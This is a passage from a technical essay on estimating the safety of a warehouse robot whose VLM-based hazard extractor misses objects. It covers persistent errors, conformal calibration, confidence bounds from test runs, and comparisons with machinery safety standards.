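P(at least 14 misses in 55 frames) = Σ_{l=14}^{55} C(55, l) p^l (1 − p)^{55−l} ≈ 1.15×10⁻⁵,

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames out of 55. For crowded scenes they had only 67 frames. The miss rate in these was lower, 4.5%, but the upper limit was 11%, which raises the probability to 2×10⁻³. Crowded scenes therefore contribute almost nine tenths of the combined bound of 10⁻⁴ per approach, mainly for lack of data. With a stopped car every 500 m, that bound allows one crash in about 125 hours of driving.

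The result depends heavily on misses being independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in 10,000 went undetected throughout the approach, that alone would double the bound.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reuse the scenario for a camera-based detector. Nine misses in a row lose the car, and five more lead to a crash. But they calculate their crash bound by multiplying a miss rate of 23% by the frequency of stopped cars, which ignores this sequence and assumes that every missed car leads to a crash. The result is 5.1×10⁻⁴ per frame, over 2,000 times the figure of Salay and colleagues.

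That is a safe assumption if the data consist of single photographs, which don't show how long a miss lasts. The duration matters a great deal. If misses occurred independently at a rate of 23%, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames would be about 40%, but the probability of 14 consecutive misses among them would be about 4 in 100 million.

### Why the longest gap matters

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied the length of gaps in detection. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and gave Apollo the true positions of other road users, with some detections removed. The simulated car approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light. A two-state random process switched the vehicle ahead between visible and invisible to Apollo. They varied the share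 of time it was visible and the average time between switches, and ran each setting at least 30 times.

More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the car detected the vehicle about 75% of the time. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much stronger effect. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even when it detected the vehicle infrequently.

Short errors can still be harmful, though. In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road, and the tracker sometimes mistook them for a new object. When this happened in nearly half the frames, the car could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

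*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that at highway speed, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision when the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

An error rate per frame doesn't capture any of this. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They counted every frame as a separate error and estimated one severe collision every 0.4 hours, under worst-case assumptions about the traffic. Counting each miss once would give about one every 2.4 hours. They note that one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames produce the same error rate but very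 different risks, and they plan to include duration in later work.

### How many chances the example robot has

*Hardware faults that matter* (2022) converts reaction time into frames. Half a second at 30 frames per second is 15 frames, and a miss counts as persistent if it affects at least ten of them. The same conversion works for queries. If a robot travels a distance d between first seeing a hazard and entering the forbidden area, at speed v and with τ seconds between queries, it makes at least

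k = ⌊d/(vτ)⌋

queries on the way, where the brackets mean rounding down. The example robot sees a wet patch from 4 m away and reaches it in 16 seconds, so k is 3. If it remembers every constraint it finds, it drives onto the wet patch only if all three queries miss it.

For the forklift, d is only 3 m because the forbidden area starts one metre before the forklift, so k is 2. Any delay between taking an image and obeying the resulting constraint shortens d further, and such delays caused some of CORE's failures.

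### A model of errors that last

The simplest model of lasting errors is a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability that a query is uncovered depends only on whether the previous one was. Let p be the *persistence*, the probability that a query is uncovered given that the previous one was, and let a be the probability that it is uncovered given that the previous one was covered. If a share α of all queries is uncovered in the long run, then

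α = αp + (1 − α)a, so a = α(1 − p)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.01 and p = 0.9, a is about 0.00101. A run of uncovered queries lasts 1/(1 − p) = 10 queries on average, or 50 seconds.

An episode has no uncovered query if the first query is covered and the chain stays in that state for the other 119:

P(no uncovered query) = (1 − α)(1 − a)^119 ≈ 0.878.

The probability of at least one is therefore about 12%, compared with 70% for independent errors.

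A run of at least three can start at the first query, with probability αp² = 0.0081. It can also start at any of the next 117 queries, if the previous query is covered and this one and the next two are not. Each of these starts has probability

(1 − α) a p² = α(1 − p)p² = 0.00081.

The expected number of such runs is 0.0081 + 117 × 0.00081 ≈ 0.103. A few episodes contain two, so the probability of at least one is slightly lower, at 9.9%. If errors are independent, p equals α, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.012%.

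| Persistence | At least one uncovered query | At least three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 70% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 14% |
| 0.67 | 34% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Clustering concentrates misses in fewer episodes, which improves safety if a single miss is fatal but reduces it if the robot relies on later queries to correct a miss. Raising the persistence from 0.01 to 0.9 makes three misses in a row over 800 times as likely, although the per-query error rate stays at 1%.

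The last column peaks at a persistence of about two thirds. Below that, runs of misses are common but usually end before the third query, and above it they are long but rare. The chance of three misses in a row is too high for the 5% target at any persistence between about 0.24 and 0.96. Assuming a very high persistence would not be a cautious choice for the warehouse's operators, because it would lower the estimated risk.

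### Estimating persistence from labelled episodes

To estimate p, the operators can take every uncovered query that is followed by another in the same episode and calculate the share for which the next query is also uncovered. In the data of Oboril and colleagues, where frames are 0.2 seconds apart, the 17 missed frames form three runs, so 14 of the 17 are followed by another miss, which gives a persistence of 0.82. If the Markov model were right, almost none of that dependence would remain after 5 seconds, so the operators need episodes recorded at their own query interval.

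The operators also need many episodes. Ninety episodes contain 10,800 queries, of which about 108 are uncovered, but at a persistence of 0.9 these form only about 11 runs. Even if the model is right, the estimate of persistence then has a margin of error of about ±0.06. The probability of three misses in a row is 13% at a persistence of 0.84 and 5% at 0.96, so the operators still wouldn't know whether they meet the target. Runs in the same episode may also share a cause, such as glare, so the operators should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole episodes.

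Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a continuous-time Markov chain to design a cruise controller that tolerates missed detections (*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*). Their stability condition depends on the rates at which detection fails and recovers, so the designer must know these rates beforehand. Rates measured on dry days may not hold in the rain. The theorem also bounds only the average squared error, not the probability of a collision during a drive.

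### When the cause is the object itself

In a Markov chain, a run of ten misses is as likely to end at the next query as a run of one. That is implausible if the extractor fails because it doesn't recognise a certain machine. Suppose the first query misses a hazard with probability 1%. In nine tenths of these cases, the extractor never recognises the object, and in the rest the miss is a one-off. The persistence is then about 0.9, as in the chain, but extra queries are worth much less:

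| Queries before the hazard | All miss, Markov chain | All miss, unrecognisable objects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 0.59% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.9% |

With three queries, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The operators can check by comparing how often a run of misses continues after one miss, after two and after three. If that frequency keeps rising, some objects or scenes are probably harder than others, and the chain understates the risk of long runs.

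Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) found such a rise in *From Seeing to Reporting* when they asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 to point to a named element on a screenshot. If the first call was wrong, a second was right 18% of the time. If both were wrong, a third was right 7.5% of the time. The model therefore failed again with probability 0.82 after one miss and 0.925 after two.

### Asking the same model again

Other tests also show that repeated calls tend to fail on the same images. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six VLMs on following coloured paths through an image, and ran each model three times on 300 images. Agreement between runs on which images a model got right, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 74% of the time.

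These values roughly indicate persistence when the view doesn't change. If two runs have the same error rate α, the probability that one fails given that the other did is α + κ(1 − α), where κ is kappa. At α = 0.01, the measured range corresponds to a persistence of 0.64 to 0.96. The assumed 0.9 is within this range, but the example robot moves 1.25 m between images, so its persistence could be lower.

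A majority vote can even lower accuracy. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, compared with 78.5% for a single call. The runs often misread a scene in the same way, so the vote returned the same wrong answer.

A new view of the scene is more useful than voting over several clicks. Shi and colleagues had the models point to a target and then look again at an enlarged section around that point. This reduced misses by 65% for Gemini 3.8 and 41% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, but made no significant difference for GPT-6.1. Voting over three clicks reduced misses by at most 13%. A robot could similarly zoom in on part of an image or turn its camera.

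Querying a different model also helps. On 600 screenshots, GPT-6.1 missed 82 targets, and at least one of two other models found 39 of them. Choosing the right answer among the three caused further errors, but a safety filter can avoid that choice by enforcing every constraint that any of the models lists, although this produces more false prohibitions.

Adding more models can only help so much. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 VLMs from eight families and found their errors overlapped so much that the models were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

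A different kind of sensor fails for different reasons, so its errors should overlap less with the camera's. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, added a sparse six-laser LiDAR to a camera-based detector. A tracking score that penalises missed vehicles, false detections and mistaken identities rose from 42.6 to 46.5, but only when the tracker kept a record of which LiDAR detections had turned out to be false. Without that record, the score fell to 33.4, worse than with the camera alone. The score doesn't measure how often both sensors miss the same vehicle, which is the number a safety argument would need. In the warehouse, a laser scanner could catch a ladder that the VLM misses, but it might not detect a wet floor.

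### Driving more slowly

A slower robot gets more queries before it reaches a hazard, which makes it much less likely to miss the hazard every time if the queries are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) calculates the probability that an aircraft misses every opportunity to detect a conflict before another aircraft comes too close. This probability falls from 0.319% with 5 seconds of warning to 0.089% with 6 and 0.025% with 7, assuming each message is an independent chance to detect the conflict.

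The benefit is much smaller when errors persist. If the example robot halves its speed, it gets six queries before a wet patch instead of three. At a persistence of 0.9, the probability that all of them miss the patch falls only from 0.81% to 0.59%. Querying once a second at the original speed would lower it only to 0.73%, because errors one second apart are more alike.

Slowing down could help even less if errors depend on the viewpoint rather than on time. At half the speed, the robot moves 62 cm between images, so consecutive views are more similar. If the persistence is 0.9 per 1.25 m travelled, halving the speed reduces the probability of missing the wet patch only to 0.77%.

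*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) uses parameters that fit this pattern. In its model of driving between intersections, a car overlooks a hazard for an average of 0.8 seconds at high speed and 1.6 seconds at low speed. Even so, a lower speed makes collisions less severe and shortens the robot's stopping distance.

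### Remembering constraints

All of this assumes that the robot remembers what it has found. If it acts only on the latest answer, a single miss close to the hazard can be enough to cause harm, even if every earlier query found the hazard, because the robot travels 1.25 m before the next query.

A tracker should keep an undetected object for longer if the detector's misses tend to persist from one time step to the next. Motro and Ghosh give the example of a distant car that their detector lost for three time steps and then found again. If the detector misses 5% of objects, independently at each time step, three misses in a row are so unlikely that the tracker's estimated probability that the car exists falls from 99.9% to 11%. If misses tend to persist, the estimate falls only to 87.5%.

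In the tests, modelling persistent misses raised the tracking score by at most 1.3 points, while modelling persistent false detections raised it by 5 to 14 points. Memory preserves false constraints as well as true ones, so a robot that never discards any could end up with constraints on every side.

A common compromise is to drop a constraint only after several answers in a row omit it. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) does this for a system that warns pedestrians of obstacles, so that a warning continues through short detection gaps. The system also requires an obstacle to appear in several frames before a warning starts. Together, the two rules improved the warnings considerably when people had marked the objects in the camera images. They helped little with automatic detection, partly because the system confused one object with another.

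The example robot's misses come in long runs. At a persistence of 0.9, a rule that drops a constraint after three misses would fail in 81% of these runs. To outlast 95% of them, the robot would have to keep each constraint through 29 misses, or nearly two and a half minutes. For stationary hazards, it is simpler to keep a constraint until the robot has had a clear view of the place from another side. Remembering constraints does not help with a hazard that the extractor has never found.

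### Misses that matter

Most misses involve objects the robot is not about to hit. Salvi and colleagues counted a miss as hazardous only if the missed car was in a marked region ahead. Their detector missed at least one object in roughly 40% of the validation images, but only about 0.5% contained a hazardous miss. Oboril and colleagues estimate that even a severe miss on a motorway coincides with a dangerous traffic situation only about 20% of the time.

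The 10% probability of three uncovered queries in a row therefore overstates the example robot's risk. It includes runs of misses in which the extractor overlooks a ladder at the far end of a hall, and runs in which it misses three different objects once each. If one in five of these runs involved a single hazard on the robot's path, the risk would be about 2%, within the 5% target. The operators would have to measure that share, which could change if the robot took different routes.

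They could also avoid the Markov model by changing the score used to calibrate on whole episodes. Each hazard the robot approaches would get a score of 1 minus the highest confidence it received in any query made while there was still time to avoid it. If a ladder gets confidences of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.5 in three such queries, its score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The episode's score is the highest score of any hazard.

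If the robot remembers constraints and new episodes are exchangeable with the recorded ones, the conformal threshold at δ = 0.05 ensures that, with probability at least 95%, the extractor finds every approached hazard at least once in time. As with the worst-query score, this guarantee holds however the errors depend on one another. The threshold is less strict than one based on the worst query, so the robot obeys fewer false prohibitions. But the threshold doesn't help with an object that the extractor never recognises, which still gets the worst possible score.

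## Testing whole tasks instead of adding up query errors

The warehouse's operators can also estimate the episode risk without analysing queries. They let the finished robot carry out complete tasks and count how many include anything unsafe. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai do this in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) for a simulated car that must overtake a slower vehicle despite oncoming traffic.

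The car's ordinary controller drives forward and ignores the other two vehicles. A neural network estimates how large a safety margin the car would keep if a learned backup policy took over. When this estimate for the next state, minus a conformal margin, is zero or less, the backup policy takes control. Tabbara and colleagues computed the conformal margin from 10,000 states, one from each recorded run. But the margin changes when the car switches controllers, and therefore which states it reaches, so they test the finished system separately:

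1. Draw N starting states at random and run the whole system from each, with the filter switched on.
2. Score each run by its worst safety margin, J = min_t h(x_t). Here h is based on the distances to the other vehicles and the edges of the road, and is zero or negative in a failure.
3. Count the runs with J ≤ 0. Call this number k.
4. Turn N and k into a bound on the probability that a new run fails.

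As with calibration on whole episodes, it doesn't matter how errors within a run depend on one another.

Tabbara and colleagues trained five networks, each with its own backup policy, and also combined them into an *ensemble*. The ensemble uses the ordinary controller as long as at least one network rates the next state as safe. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy of the most confident network. They tested each version in 50 runs of up to 200 steps.

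| Filter | Conformal margin | Unsafe runs out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Ensemble | – | 2 |

Network 2 failed most often, even though it has the widest margin of the five and would seem the most cautious judged by margin alone. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that its backup policy takes over too early, in states unlike those it was trained on. The network's estimates may also be poor, since inaccurate estimates widen the margin.

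### One calibration set out of many

Tabbara and colleagues turn the count into a bound using a result about how conformal coverage varies between calibration sets. The *realised coverage* is the probability that a new case is covered given the calibration set actually drawn, not averaged over all possible sets.

Suppose the n calibration scores are independent and without ties, and the threshold is the j-th smallest. The realised coverage then follows the distribution Beta(j, n + 1 − j), which has mean j/(n + 1). It is below some value c exactly when at least j of the n scores fall in the lowest fraction c of the score distribution. Each score does so with probability c, so

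P(realised coverage < c) = Σ_{i=j}^{n} C(n, i) c^i (1 − c)^{n−i}.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates a robot's filter for a Jenga task with n = 30 and α = 0.1. The threshold is the 28th smallest score, so the realised coverage follows Beta(28, 3), with a mean of 90.3% and a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The coverage has a 41% chance of being below 90% and a 4% chance of being below 80%. For a simulated car, the same paper uses 500 cases with α = 0.05, which reduces the standard deviation to about one percentage point.

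Like Ren and colleagues, *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses a stricter threshold because its calibration data stay fixed while the car drives. It raises the quantile level by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration cases and β is the permitted probability that the calibration set gives less than the target coverage. With this formula, 95% coverage with 95% confidence requires 600 cases. With the exact Beta distribution, 59 cases are enough if the highest score is the threshold, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to calculate the size of its calibration set.

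The saving depends on independent data. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that realised coverage may not follow the Beta distribution if the scores depend on one another or the new cases come from a different source.

### What a count of failures proves

Tabbara and colleagues state in their theorem that the probability of a safe run follows Beta(N − k, k + 1). To prove it, they set α = (k + 1)/(N + 1), which they can do only after counting the failures, but conformal prediction requires α to be fixed before the count.

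In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) had already criticised three earlier papers for this kind of argument. In their example with two test runs, the conformal prediction for the next run, at a suitable level, is "safe" unless both test runs failed, in which case it is "safe or unsafe". Suppose the system fails half the time. The theorem guarantees, for instance, that the prediction has at least 60% coverage with probability at least 16%. This holds only because both test runs fail with probability 25%, and "safe or unsafe" is always correct. The theorem therefore puts no limit on the failure rate.

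Coppola and Mazo recommend the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a standard method for estimating a proportion. Its upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) p^i (1 − p)^{N−i} = 0.05.

This gives the same number as the 5th percentile of Tabbara and colleagues' Beta distribution, so their result can be repaired by reading that percentile as a 95% lower confidence limit on the proportion of safe runs. They plot the distribution for several values of N but don't state a certified rate. For the ensemble's two failures in 50 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 12.1%, so at least 87.9% of runs are safe with 95% confidence. The mean of the Beta distribution is 94.1%, but it is not a guarantee.

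Recording how close the robot comes to a forbidden area in each task also gives more information than counting failures. Suppose the operators decide in advance to run 59 tasks, and the smallest distance across all of them is 12 cm. They can then say with 95% confidence that the robot will stay at least 12 cm away in at least 95% of future tasks.

### How many tasks to run

If a robot completes n independent tasks without a failure, its probability of failing a task is below δ with 95% confidence when (1 − δ)^n ≤ 0.05. For δ = 0.05, this takes 59 tasks. In general, the 95% upper limit on this probability after n tasks without a failure is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

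A test that permits no failures rejects many robots that are safe enough. Passing any of the tests in the table supports a risk below 5% with 95% confidence.

| Failures permitted | Tasks | Driving time | Chance of passing if true risk is 1% | Chance of passing if true risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 9 h 50 min | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 15 h 30 min | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 20 h 40 min | 87% | 55% |
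| 3 | 153 | 25 h 30 min | 93% | 63% |

At 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the numbers of tasks fall to 45, 77, 105 and 132. The paper proposes such tests for buyers who receive a control policy as a black box. It counts an uncompleted task as a failure, because otherwise a robot that stops immediately would pass.

The operators have to choose a row before they start testing. If they plan 59 tasks but extend the test to 93 after a single failure, a robot with a true risk of 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 4.8%.

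The tasks also have to be independent and representative. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before each run and draw new starting states and noise. Operators cannot reset a warehouse this way, and 59 tasks run on one sunny afternoon share the same light and parked forklifts. The operators should spread the tests over different days and shifts.

Tests in one building don't give a bound for another either. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a similar problem by sampling both tasks and runs of each task. More runs make the estimate for each sampled task more precise, while more tasks support a stronger claim about new tasks. A manufacturer making a claim about new warehouses would likewise have to test in many warehouses.

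### When a person marks the failure

The constraint extractor can't be used to judge whether a task was safe, because a hazard it misses would never count as a failure. A person can judge this by watching the robot, which takes much less work than labelling every image (7,080 images for 59 tasks).

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a person watches recorded or simulated runs of a quadcopter and stops each one at the moment it becomes unsafe. The method stores the state at that moment and marks nearby states as suspect. Conformal prediction sets how close a state must be to a stored one to count as suspect. In a new run, the system gives a warning when the quadcopter reaches a suspect state.

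The guarantee covers a whole run, although the method calibrates on only one state from each unsafe run. If an unsafe run produces no warning at all, it produces none at the moment when the person would have stopped it. The probability of this is at most ε, the chosen miss rate. If a share β of all runs becomes unsafe, then

P(a run becomes unsafe without a warning) ≤ εβ.

For tests with a real quadcopter, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for example because the quadcopter flew through a ladder instead of around it. The researchers took β, the share of flights that are unsafe, to be exactly 52% and chose a miss rate of ε = 0.096, so that the limit εβ was about 5%. With 95% confidence, β could be as high as 61%, which would raise the limit to 5.8%. The miss rate ε is an average over the sets of unsafe flights the researchers might have collected.

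A warning also has to lead to a safe reaction. The researchers added a backup controller that steers towards earlier safe flights. In a simulation with ε = 0.1, it reduced collisions from 52% to 14% in one set of 50 runs, where εβ was 5.2%. Over 20 repetitions, the collision rate was close to εβ. Forbidding the suspect region instead worked less well, with collisions in 32% of runs. The quadcopter took different routes and collided near the corners of obstacles, where the stored failures gave little information.

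In 30 real flights, the quadcopter avoided some of the behaviour the person had objected to. Even with no failures, 30 runs can only show that the risk of failure is below 9.5%, so neither these flights nor CORE's 30 unsafe trials could have shown that it was below 5%.

### From tasks to hours

A robot that works continuously completes six ten-minute tasks an hour. If 5% of them include something unsafe, that makes 0.3 unsafe tasks an hour, or about one every three hours and 20 minutes.

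Machinery safety standards use much lower rates. ISO 13849-1 grades a machine's safety functions, such as stopping when a scanner detects someone nearby, by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The ranges below come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, which cites the 2006 edition. IDEC, another manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the same range for level a. The last column applies the rule of 3/n to the upper end of each range.

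| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Test hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| b | 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

The earlier standards for industrial robots required level d for safety functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 editions largely replace this rule with separate levels for individual functions. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* gives 4.43×10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour as one accepted limit.

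The warehouse's target of 0.3 unsafe tasks per hour is 3,000 times the upper end of level a and 300,000 times that of level d. But the standard's rates are for failures of a safety function, and neither those failures nor unsafe tasks necessarily injure anyone. If a scanner stops working, nobody gets hurt unless someone is in the way before the fault is noticed. A task can be unsafe just because the robot came within 90 cm of a forklift instead of one metre.

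Engineers also obtain the two rates differently. They usually calculate the rate in the standard from a model of the control system. DGUV's *Safety of machine controls to EN ISO 13849*, from Germany's accident insurers, explains that this calculation needs only a few parameters. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) offers more detailed calculations with Markov models for systems with one or two channels, with or without diagnostics. A VLM can overlook a ladder even when every component is working, so a model of component faults would not predict the error.

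The comparison is still a good reason for the operators not to rely on the VLM to protect people. A conventional scanner with a certified stop function can protect them, while the VLM adds constraints for hazards the scanner can't recognise. Testing alone could not qualify the VLM's filter for level d, because the 3 million hours needed would take one robot over 340 years of continuous driving.

### Choosing a design before testing it

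A whole-task test counts every accident in the tested tasks as a failure, so nobody has to model causes such as clustered misses, a filter that finds no feasible action, or a constraint that arrives too late. The test also covers the images the robot sees as a result of its own constraints. Query-level methods require assumptions about all of this.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes the corresponding trade-off for policies trained on recorded data. A certificate calculated from the data is available before the policy runs, while one based on test episodes requires running it. The tests also reveal individual episodes that exceed the cost budget, which an average can hide. Even an oracle used for comparison exceeded its budget in a quarter of episodes, because the safety criterion limited only the average cost.

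However, the result applies only to the exact system the operators tested. A new version of the VLM, a different threshold or a move to another building requires a new test of at least 59 tasks. If the VLM runs on a supplier's servers, an update could invalidate the result without the operators noticing. A count of failures also doesn't show which part of the system to improve.

It makes sense, then, to use query-level analysis to choose a design and whole-task tests to check it. The example robot in the previous section had a roughly estimated risk of 2% per task, within the 5% target. A robot with that risk would pass the 59-task test only 30% of the time, so the operators should improve it first or plan a longer test.

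The operators can use the labelled queries to decide what to improve. If the extractor usually misses the same hazard several times in a row, querying every second instead of every five seconds will hardly help, but a second look at an enlarged part of the image might. Suppose this halves the risk to 1%. The robot would then have a 93% chance of passing the test, which allows up to three failures in 153 tasks. Before the test, the operators freeze the model version, threshold, filter and speed. They then run the 153 tasks, excluding any episodes they used to choose the design.

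New episodes are essential because the best result among several designs is partly luck. If five designs each have a true 5% risk of failing a task, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them completes 59 tasks without a failure. For the same reason, a bound on the failure risk of Tabbara and colleagues' network 3 would have to come from new runs rather than the 50 in which it failed once.

If the robot fails the test, the operators can check the logs of each unsafe task to see whether the hazard was missing from every answer, its constraint came too late, or the filter had no feasible action. They can then fix the problem and repeat the test with new tasks.

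The operators can also learn more from each test by placing a hazard on the robot's path. Suppose one ordinary task in ten has such a hazard, and the other tasks are safe. If the robot safely completes 59 tasks with a staged hazard, the operators can be 95% confident that its risk in such tasks is below 5%, and therefore that its overall risk is below 0.5%. Demonstrating this with ordinary tasks would take about 600 of them. But the operators have to know how often hazards occur, and the staged ones have to be as hard to recognise as those the robot will meet.
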